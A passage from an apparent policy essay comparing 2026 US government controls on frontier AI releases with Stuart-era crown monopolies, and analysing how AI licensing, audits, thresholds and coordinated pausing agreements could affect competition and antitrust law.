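The government's stated reason was to gain time. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios Fable had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their defenses, perhaps within weeks. A short delay could make sense for a tool that finds security flaws, because defenders can use it to fix their systems before attackers get access. White House spokesman Kush Desai said the administration was working with industry to balance innovation against security concerns affecting the United States and its allies.

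Several outside writers take the danger seriously. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the controls may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, though possibly a misguided or disproportionate one. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials use blunt measures because they have no standard way to evaluate a model and no milder remedy. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the order's government-run test a sound foundation for a compulsory system later. Even Anthropic, while objecting to the shutdown, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

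The evidence for this particular shutdown is weaker. CEPA, a foreign policy institute, says the government reviewed and cleared Fable before its launch, then reversed itself within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. The official quoted by Transformer said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Both accounts could be partly true, because there was no formal clearance in June. It is harder to explain why a ban on foreigners was the right response to a hacking tool. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while Anthropic's own foreign engineers lost access. Transformer argues that officials knew the company would have to shut off access for everyone, and wanted that result.

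Some critics suspect that the administration acted out of a grudge against Anthropic. In February, the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Adam Thierer, a libertarian quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), alleged that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". Allies of the administration denied that the earlier dispute played any part.

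OpenAI's experience is some evidence on whether the government was retaliating against Anthropic, as Lee (2026) recognized at the time in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the government but also had to limit a release, which makes pure retaliation less likely. The government still treated Anthropic more harshly, giving it an order after launch, while OpenAI received a request before launch. That difference might reflect hostility, or only Anthropic's reported refusal to pause. No public evidence settles which explanation is right, and a developer that has to guess why it was punished may decide to avoid annoying the government about anything.

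### How the practice compares with the crown grants

Of the six features that made crown grants abusive, official discretion fits the American practice best. Officials deal with named companies one at a time, without published standards, and can change their minds. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A patentee under James I was in much the same position, because his privilege lasted only while the Privy Council favored it.

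The modern practice is more secretive than the old one. "Letters patent" means open letters, and the crown addressed them to the public so that everyone would know whom to obey. This meant a glassmaker in 1615 could find out the terms of the grant that was ruining him. An AI developer whom the White House did not invite to its August meetings cannot read the framework.

The present practice does not closely resemble royal grants in exclusivity. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI received a sole right to anything, and both lost sales. Their competitors remained free to sell, and the framework does not restrict open models once their developers have released them. The trusted partners look more like patentees, because they get something that others are denied. A bank gains an advantage from the state if it can search its software with a new model weeks before other banks can. So far these privileges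 seem to have lasted weeks, whereas an English patent lasted years. But the order sets no limit on how long "early" access may continue, and Just Security's article on the "chokepoint state" warns that the circle of partners could become permanent.

The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials approve them. This is more orderly than granting a salt monopoly to a Privy Council clerk, but it would also let an administration secretly favor its friends. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner before an election and the Democratic National Committee is not.

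Nothing in the reported terms shows that the government sold its approval. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick said more vaguely that two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). But in August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. An official who wanted to charge for approving an AI model could cite that agreement as a precedent.

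An approval could resemble a royal grant even if the developer paid the government nothing, since Elizabeth and James collected little cash from their monopolies and used them largely as rewards. The modern equivalent would be approval in return for political support. The Brennan Center reports that some AI developers made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while they were lobbying for exemptions from regulation. It does not show that any developer won approval for a release by donating, and outsiders could hardly prove or disprove this because the approval records are secret.

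Competitors have some influence over enforcement, but far less than the patentees had. Amazon's warning seems to have set off the June shutdown, and Amazon stood to gain customers from it but also to lose money on its investment in Anthropic. However, Amazon could not search Anthropic's offices or seize its computers, whereas the Westminster soap company searched independent soap boilers' premises and seized their property. Under the December commitments, each company is to pay for audits of itself, not of its competitors.

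The courts are also more useful to a company today than they were to Isaac Bungar. The Privy Council stopped his suit against the glass patent, whereas the White House cannot cancel a trial, and a judge ruled against the Defense Department in Anthropic's other dispute. But Congress exempted decisions under the export act from the general law on challenging agency actions in court, so a company mostly has to argue that officials broke the Constitution or exceeded their powers, and it must be willing to sue the officials who will review its next model.

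The evidence is mixed on whether the terms serve their public purpose. Testing models for hacking ability before release directly addresses the danger, unlike a starch patent that was supposed to save wheat. But the government has weakened some of its own expert agencies. The Brennan Center notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is partly responsible for the tests, has lost a third of its staff.

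### The power to excuse people from the law

The present American practice may resemble the crown's dispensing power, the power to excuse named people from a statute, more closely than it resembles monopoly. Sir Edward Dyer's patent let him use this power to excuse tanners. James II used it to let Catholics hold offices that Parliament had closed to them, and in 1686 the judges upheld his right to do so in the case of Sir Edward Hales, an army officer. After James lost the throne, the Bill of Rights of 1689 declared the dispensing power illegal "as it hath been assumed and exercised of late".

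The treatment of Mythos in late June looks similar to a royal grant. A ban applied to almost everyone, and officials then lifted it for a few organizations they had chosen. In both cases, freedom to act depended on the favor of those in power rather than on a rule that others could also use.

The American practice differs from James II's in the source of the power. He set aside a prohibition that Parliament had made and wanted enforced. The Commerce Department imposed and then withdrew its own prohibition, under a statute in which Congress had provided for licenses. The senators stressed in August that officials were using authority delegated by Congress and therefore had to keep Congress informed. Congress can also take that authority back, even over a president's veto if two-thirds of each house agree, whereas Parliament could not override a king who refused a bill.

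If the department's critics are right about export law, a better precedent is the Case of Proclamations of 1610. Edward Coke and other judges advised James I that he could not use a proclamation to forbid what the law allowed. On the critics' reading, the department did much the same when it treated access to a chatbot as an export. The comparison fails if the department's reading is correct, because Congress would already have given it that power.

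The GPT-5.6 case fits neither precedent, because the government did not excuse OpenAI from a law or forbid it to do anything. OpenAI did what officials asked, and officials could make similar requests of any developer. Section 3(c) of the executive order would offer little protection, because a president can revoke an order as easily as sign one. The monarch could likewise revoke Elizabeth's proclamation of 1601.

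## How could an AI license shut out competitors?

Favoritism, which made the crown monopolies notorious, is possible whenever officials can refuse approval without giving reasons. The firm that benefits need not be the largest. Anthropic was among the market leaders when the Commerce Department's order took its models off the market in June 2026. Published conditions, written reasons and a right to sue would limit favoritism. The present American framework, which the Center for American Progress calls "voluntary" in name only, gives developers few of these protections.

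But a license can also shut out competitors when honest officials treat every applicant alike.

### What compliance costs

Tests, lawyers and paperwork may cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. In the earlier invented market, demand follows P = 100 − Q and each unit costs 20 to make. If n equal firms each choose their own output, every firm sells 80/(n + 1) units and earns 80/(n + 1) on each, so its yearly profit before paying for the license is (80/(n + 1))². If the license costs F a year, firms can stay only if that profit is at least F, so the number that can survive is 80/√F − 1, rounded down.

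| Yearly cost of the license | Firms that can survive | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 30 |
| 400 | 3 | 40 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 60 |

Without a fixed cost, competition would push the price toward 20. At the three costs in the table, each firm's profit exactly covers its license, so the higher price pays for compliance work. When the cost falls between these values, the firms already in the market keep some profit. At the cost of 800 used earlier, for example, the one surviving firm keeps 800 of its 1,600 profit after paying for the license.

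The model leaves out that a license might reassure buyers and so increase demand, and that a rich company from another industry could enter and absorb losses for years. The most important omission is the cost of training, which already limits entry. If training costs each firm 300 a year, only three firms can survive even with no license, and a license costing 75 leaves the number at three. The license would have to cost more than 100, a third of the training cost, to drive one of them out.

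Published estimates of real compliance costs are far below a third. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which argued for stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the toughest draft of Europe's AI law. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the parts of its estimate add up to about €0.8 million, or 1.34 percent of the developer's investment. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, they add up to €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent. The larger model uses a hundred times as much computing power but costs less than twice as much to bring into compliance, so the smaller model's compliance cost is about nineteen times as large a share of investment. The percentages are low partly because the investment includes buying the chips, so compliance would take a larger share of the budget of a developer that rents its computing power.

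Other estimates are rougher. A writer for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) asked leading language models how much work New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, would require in its first year. Their answers implied between 1,070 and 2,810 hours, roughly the work of one full-time employee. In an earlier test, AEI reported, two models estimated that a California risk-assessment rule would take 400 to 580 hours in the first year. The official estimate was 120, and it is unclear which is right. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites much higher estimates for the European law, up to €400,000 for some types of AI system and up to 17 percent of a system's total cost. The 17 percent figure is plausible only for systems that cost about €2.4 million or less, since 17 percent of €2.4 million is about €400,000.

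Frontier developers spend far more than that. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the €1.4 million in The Future Society's estimate would pay for less than half an hour of this spending.

A newcomer may spend much less than the leading developers, partly because it has less money and partly because it can skip much of their research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of the models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments, so a competitor that learns which methods worked could copy the result for a fraction of the cost. The less a newcomer needs to spend on development, the larger the share of its budget a fixed compliance cost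 would take.

None of these estimates covers a license based on catastrophic risk, which could require months of testing in secure facilities. OpenAI's president said in testimony cited by Epoch AI that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If such a license cost $50 million, it would equal 0.1 percent of that spending, but half the money of a start-up that had raised $100 million. A government could limit this barrier by running the expensive tests itself and charging applicants according to their size.

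### When customers prefer a large supplier

Regulation can also favor large firms by leading customers to choose them over smaller suppliers. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers good evidence because researchers could observe websites changing suppliers around May 25, 2018, when enforcement began.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites through that year. They visited the sites while appearing to be in France, and recorded which outside companies supplied services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after enforcement began, sites were using 15 percent fewer of these suppliers. Concentration, a measure of how far a few suppliers dominate a market, had risen 17 percent. Sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, and companies owned by Google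 and Facebook gained market share.

Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, concentration rose 25.3 percent at first and was still 6.3 percent above its earlier level by then. Johnson and colleagues are more confident about the first week than about the recovery, because the market was already growing and they had no clean comparison group. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore the law. The study measured market shares, not prices, so it does not show that anyone paid more.

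These suppliers lost business under the GDPR even though none of them needed a license to operate. The websites that left them may have wanted a better product or less legal risk. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might likewise prefer a company with a large legal department. An open-criteria license could help a newcomer by showing a cautious customer that the small firm had passed the same tests as the large one. But it would hurt an unlicensed firm, even one that the law had exempted.

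### Who writes the standards

Officials who need a standard for safe AI will probably begin with what the leading companies already do, since few other examples exist. Those companies then comply at little extra cost, while a competitor has to change its methods. For instance, if a rule required developers to monitor a model's written reasoning, a competitor whose model was just as safe but did not reason in words might be unable to comply. Charles I's ban on soap made with fish oil shut out independent soap boilers in this way.

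In early 2024, Wei and colleagues, from Harvard and the research organization RAND, interviewed AI policy experts. One of them, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies might want their existing practices written into law, so that they could avoid new spending while forcing competitors to meet the same standard.

But few of the experts thought regulation would be used to block competitors. In most of the 17 interviews, they worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said developers were not seeking protection from competitors because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's revenue reached a yearly rate of $65 billion by August 2026. The other, an economist, said regulatory barriers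 hardly matter beside "billion-dollar training runs". This still applies to companies at the frontier, but less to those that follow them at lower cost.

The interviews are better evidence of what informed people feared than of what companies were doing. The sample was small and excluded anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

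They were more concerned about where regulators would get their expertise. One expected companies to compete to hire the staff who wrote the first AI rules, and another compared the situation to the 1950s, when few nuclear experts worked outside the industry. Companies also pay for some technical posts in government. These arrangements can make rules more workable, but an official who hopes for a job at a leading company has a reason to judge its methods favorably.

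Newcomers, like incumbents, can gain influence through well-connected people. Two interviewees mentioned the French start-up Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, lobbied for a provision in Europe's AI law that would have exempted the company. However, few start-ups have a former senior official among their founders.

Developers also know far more than the government about their own models and can choose what to disclose. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn for help to dominant companies that are "not disinterested". A regulator could reduce this dependence by employing its own testers and demanding the same data from every applicant. It could also judge results instead of methods, but only where it can measure those results reliably.

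### Waiting in line, and models already on sale

Slow licensing favors companies that already have a product to sell. Suppose a start-up spends $10 million a month and has no product yet. A six-month wait for approval costs it $60 million, and it may run out of money before officials decide. An established company facing the same wait can keep selling its previous model.

Waiting for official testing can also hurt the leading developer, because its new model loses value while competitors catch up. The effect on competition therefore depends on which companies have to wait. If officials test only the most advanced models, a less advanced competitor can release its model immediately. If the same small staff has to test everyone's models, a company with older products already on the market has the advantage.

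A deadline for officials would limit the delay, which is a familiar complaint about drug approval, but its effect depends on what happens if they miss it. If approval becomes automatic, an understaffed agency will let through models it has not tested. If nothing happens, officials can still take longer than the deadline allows.

Established developers gain a related advantage when a law exempts models they released before it took effect. Parliament made a similar exemption in 1624 for Mansell's existing glass patent. Suppose a license costs 400 in the invented market, but one established firm does not need one. Three firms still survive. The two licensed firms break even, while the exempt firm makes a profit of 400.

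The exempt firm has a reason to ask for stricter rules. If the license cost rose to 720, no entrant could cover it, because with two firms in the market, each would earn only 711. The exempt firm would then have the whole market and earn 1,600. In AI this advantage would fade within months as old models became obsolete, unless the exemption also covered updated versions. Lawmakers could prevent the problem by requiring existing models to pass the same tests by a fixed date.

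### Open-weight models

A license might set conditions that only some developers can meet. For example, it might require a developer to cut off dangerous users or to withdraw a model after an accident. A company can easily do either if it runs the model on its own computers, but not once it has published the weights.

Such conditions would benefit companies that sell access to closed models, at the expense of both open-model developers and companies that build on other developers' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build on others' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. The law's duties don't apply to these companies, but if licensing made open models rare, more of them would have to buy from the leading developers, which also compete with some of them.

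Regulators could avoid accidentally banning open models by testing, before release, what a model can do once others have removed its safeguards. If it is still not dangerous, the developer does not need a recall plan, which could not work for an open model. But if anyone could turn the model into a weapon, there may be no safe way to publish it. Excluding the developer would then serve the purpose of the license, but a closed competitor with an equally capable model would still profit.

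### Auditors with few clients

If a license requires an outside audit, newcomers also need an auditor willing to take them on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that, as of December 2025, outside testing was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. Testers relied on those developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and usually worked under confidential contracts written for each job.

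An auditor in that position has reason to be lenient with a client it depends on, but loses little by being strict with a small applicant. It may also know only the leaders' systems and be slow to understand a different design. Nobody has shown that AI auditors have treated newcomers unfairly, but unfair treatment would matter much more if audits were compulsory.

The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion shows how much control a client can have over an outside inquiry. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside inquiry consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

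A shortage of qualified auditors could shut out newcomers even if every auditor were impartial. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a proposal in which the more demanding audits would require months of deep access to a company. If each audit took four months, five qualified teams could complete only fifteen a year, and the companies that release the most models might book most of those audits.

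One remedy is to let more organizations qualify as auditors by giving each less access. To test how much this would weaken an audit, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors with different resources. More data and computing power helped more than access to a model's inner workings in estimating whether the model treated two groups differently, but inside access was decisive in discovering whether a developer had substituted false answers. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. They do suggest that a regulator could open some audits to many firms, but might need a few trusted teams to catch a developer that cheats. A regulator could also assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, so that no auditor depended on the developer it was judging.

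### Sacks against Amodei

Several of these arguments came up in a public dispute between David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The dispute began in October 2025, when Sacks was still in office. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

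The dispute resumed in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said this. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks then repeated the charge of capture, arguing that Anthropic wanted rules so strict that only it could easily comply, which would eliminate start-ups and open models.

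Amodei answered in a post on X that the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely was a false one. He compared fair institutions to courts, which protect weak people better than mob justice does. He argued that AI tended to concentrate power anyway, for reasons unrelated to regulation. He said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leaders and helped smaller competitors, and cited California's law, which exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He also wanted tougher tests for frontier models than for others, and rules that left room for open weights.

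Sacks disagreed, saying that a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices that issue driver's licenses, would "create long queues" and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. A few days later he attacked the idea of an AI version of FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body, and Amodei had said he supported it. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that Sacks warned the body's voluntary standards could become compulsory and harm open models.

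Some evidence supports that warning. Washington's "voluntary" tests became hard to refuse within weeks of the June executive order. New York, however, loosened its law, reducing the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delaying enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Kahn sided mostly with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The example shows that regulation doesn't always end in monopoly, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a restaurant needs far less capital and one kitchen cannot serve the whole country. A cost that closes a few restaurants out of thousands might remove one of only four or five AI developers.

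By September, Sacks wanted product liability to discipline developers instead of an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). That would spare newcomers the wait for a license. But customers might then prefer a supplier rich enough to pay damages, much as websites seem to have preferred large suppliers after the GDPR.

The charge of capture remains unproved. Anthropic had a motive to protect its position, since it reached a valuation of $965 billion in May, ahead of OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But a motive doesn't prove capture, and Congress has passed no licensing law that could show the company's influence. When Amodei wrote to Congress again around the start of December, his proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate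 AI* (2026). Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies are sincere when they accuse others of capture and the accusation serves their own interests.

People can distrust the leading AI companies and still support regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticizes Trump for saying AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

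### Do thresholds protect small firms?

Amodei's best argument was that small companies fall below the thresholds. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Davis Polk, 2026). But Amodei overstated his argument when he said that California's law "completely" exempts any company under that limit. A company under the limit that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations still has some duties, such as publishing a transparency report under New York's law. These duties are light, and no state requires a license, so the exemption does spare start-ups most of the burden.

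Few companies are above both thresholds; Brookings counts about five to eight under California's law. It also describes the computing threshold, 10^26 operations, as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That cannot be right, because The Future Society estimates that GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that many operations by 2023.

A revenue threshold protects a company while it is small, but not once it becomes a serious competitor. Anthropic's annualized revenue in August was about 130 times the $500 million limit, so a company could reach that limit while still far smaller than the leaders. At that point, $5 million in compliance costs would be only 1 percent of its revenue, and a long wait for approval could do more damage. Phasing in duties as revenue grows would avoid a sudden jump in requirements, but would leave some dangerous models under lighter rules for longer.

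A threshold based only on computing power would apply to more companies as computing gets cheaper. The Future Society put the hardware for a 10^26 model at about €1.9 billion. If that price halved every two years, it would be about €60 million after a decade. Many more companies could then afford the hardware, but the fixed cost of a license might not fall.

A license that was harmless when lawmakers wrote it could become the main barrier to entry if training costs fall, even if its terms never change. In the invented market, a license costing 75 excluded nobody when training cost 300. If training cost only 25 and no license were required, fifteen firms could survive and would charge 25. The license would raise each firm's total fixed cost to 100, so only seven could survive, and they would charge 30.

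Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let newcomers stay under the threshold. If officials respond by lowering it, they bring back the burden on small firms. CSIS notes that Europe's computing thresholds are lower than those of the American states, and that European officials can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says that many models above the European threshold are much smaller than the famous ones, and that rising compliance costs are making it harder for them to compete.

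The rules for counting a model's development cost or computing power can matter as much as the legal threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) is about laws that base duties on these measures. By Epoch AI's estimate, a threshold that counted all of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 would have captured ten times as much spending as one that counted only final training runs. A large company can pay accountants to argue about which experiments belong to which model. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage over smaller competitors by stating exactly what counts.

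Amodei also claimed that rules aimed only at the leaders would help their challengers. They could, depending on the kind of burden. Suppose one leader and one challenger share the invented market, each selling about 27 units at a price of 47. A yearly fee of 400 on the leader alone would reduce its profit but not its sales, so the challenger would gain nothing. If the rule instead added 15 to the leader's cost per unit, perhaps by making it check every request for misuse, the leader's sales would fall to about 17 and the challenger's would rise to 32. The price would rise to 52, so buyers would pay for part of the challenger's gain.

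Holding back the leader's new models could have a similar effect. Amodei argued that pacing only the very best models would help those catching up. That help would end when a challenger reached the frontier and had to follow the same rules. Until then, the leader would have good reason to ask officials to lower the threshold so that the rules covered challengers too, and it could describe the request as a safety measure.

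## Could a licensed slowdown become a cartel?

A safety test determines whether a company may release a particular model. What people in the industry call "pacing" would limit how fast the leading companies improve their models, even if every new model passed its tests. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to sell less or compete less hard. An agreement among AI developers to slow down could fit that description, whatever its purpose.

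Cartels usually limit how much their members sell, but companies can also profit by agreeing not to improve what they sell. In the invented market, two sellers each earn 711 a year. Suppose each spends 300 of that on research to keep up with the other, leaving a profit of 411. Neither can stop alone without losing customers. If both stop, they keep the same customers at the same price, and each makes the full 711. Buyers never see the better product they would have had, so they may not notice the loss.

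Carmakers have twice been accused of colluding to slow technical progress. In 1969 the U.S. Justice Department accused American manufacturers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements made the public less safe, whereas an AI slowdown is supposed to make it safer. But a slowdown would also reduce the pressure on companies to improve, as those agreements did.

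### Who has asked for a slower pace

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that governments must set the rules, not "private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors (text reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They do not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories included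 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By August 4, more than 1,300 people had signed (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

Staff of smaller venture-backed labs, such as Thinking Machines, signed alongside the leaders, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). But Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

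The dilemma in that headline is that all the labs might be safer if they slowed together, but any lab that slowed alone would fall behind. Members of a cartel have the same problem, since each gains from the agreement but gains more by secretly breaking it. A reliable way to check that every lab has slowed would therefore help a cartel as much as it would help a safety pact.

David Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants rules to protect itself from competitors is stronger against a slowdown that the leading developers negotiate among themselves. Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up". This is a serious safety argument, but a market leader could use it against any competitor that is behind.

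A government could also impose a slowdown itself. Hashim and colleagues report that the December draft of the SAFE AI Act would let federal officials limit how fast a company's models improve. When the bill's sponsors released their outline in November, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office highlighted civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but did not mention limits on the rate of improvement. Such limits go further than blocking a release, because officials could impose them before anyone had built a dangerous model. Officials would need a measure of capability that developers could not easily manipulate, and computing power may already be a poor one.

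### If the labs agree among themselves

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, whatever the reasons for them, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers and, usually, limit output. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A private plaintiff who wins can collect triple damages, as the victims of monopolists could under the Statute of 1624.

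Felstead applies these rules to a scheme that Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed a test, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. They would all resume after finding a way to reduce the danger.

If each lab decided for itself whether to stop, there would be no agreement and little legal risk, but probably not much of a pause. If the labs signed a contract to stop together, a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it outright. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop a competitor's work. The promises, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective would also give a plaintiff the evidence needed to challenge it.

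Even a court that weighed the effects might not accept safety as a defense. In 1978 an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to outsiders, but a company might have to spend years in court to find out.

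The uncertainty affects smaller steps too. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, companies that jointly limited a new model to trusted partners might be breaking the law. Companies might also be afraid to agree to give the government more than 30 days to test their models. The authors helped develop a bill on this subject, so they have an interest in stressing the problem. They also recognize that personal rivalries may keep the labs from cooperating.

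### If Congress grants an exemption

One remedy would be official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on new ones. New guidelines could reassure the labs about federal enforcement, but customers and state governments could still sue. An existing law gives joint research some protection but excludes agreements that limit output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending that law to allow such limits when they respond to a specific danger, through a transparent, temporary and reviewable process.

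The bill supported in Just Security, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is looser. Senator Adam Schiff, who later wrote the MONITOR Act, introduced it in July with the Republican Jim Banks. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce certain security risks, including help with building weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a dangerous way. The July text protects the agreements themselves, whereas an earlier version, which the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June, protected only exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating such delays.

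The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they began, but would not need its approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. That burden is a safeguard because an internal email about protecting market share could defeat the defense.

Other parts of the bill offer less protection. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), which lists Google among the supporters, says that price-fixing, market division and boycotts would remain illegal. But the bill applies that prohibition only to the clause on sharing information, not to the one on joint delays. A plain agreement on prices would probably fail the test of purpose anyway. An agreement to limit the "use" of a model is harder to classify, since capping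 the number of customers could both reduce the risk of misuse and raise the price.

The department would have to keep the companies' notices secret, so a start-up might not know that its larger competitors had agreed to a delay. The bill sets no date by which a delay, or the exemption itself, must end. The attorney general could ask a court to stop even an honest agreement, but would have to show that it was likely to increase security risks overall; showing that it harmed competition would not be enough.

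### If a regulator imposes the limit

A legal duty to slow down would remove most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys an order has not conspired with its competitors. The labs could also campaign for the order together. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads had not violated the Sherman Act by jointly seeking laws that would hurt truckers, whatever the railroads' motive.

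But a government limit with immunity can still work like a cartel. In 1943 the Court upheld a California program that made raisin growers hold back part of their crop to keep the price up. The program was lawful because the state had ordered it, even though growers had asked for it and buyers paid more as a result.

Informal encouragement gives companies much less protection. In the mid-1930s, major oil companies jointly bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 1940, ruling that they would have had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the program. The same rule would apply to a slowdown that the White House arranged by telephone, or one that state lawmakers encouraged. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and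 colleagues, 2026) urged the labs to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with outsiders able to verify it. But the lawmakers, who sponsored the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, have no power to exempt such an agreement from federal antitrust law.

### The industry codes of 1933 to 1935

The United States once let whole industries agree to limit competition for a public purpose. Between 1929 and 1933, consumer prices fell by about a quarter, and many people blamed ruinous competition for wage cuts and unemployment. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed in June 1933, each industry could write a "code of fair competition". Codes had to set minimum wages and maximum hours, and most also regulated how companies competed. The act suspended the antitrust laws for anyone who followed an approved code.

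An industry's trade association usually wrote the first draft of its code. The National Recovery Administration, a new federal agency, held a hearing and negotiated changes before Roosevelt or the agency approved the code. The approved code bound every company in the industry, even those that had opposed it, and a company could be fined $500 for each day it violated the code. The act required associations to be representative, and it forbade codes that promoted monopoly or oppressed small firms. But the agency approved more than 500 codes in under two years, so its staff had little time to examine them. Committees drawn largely from the industry administered the codes.

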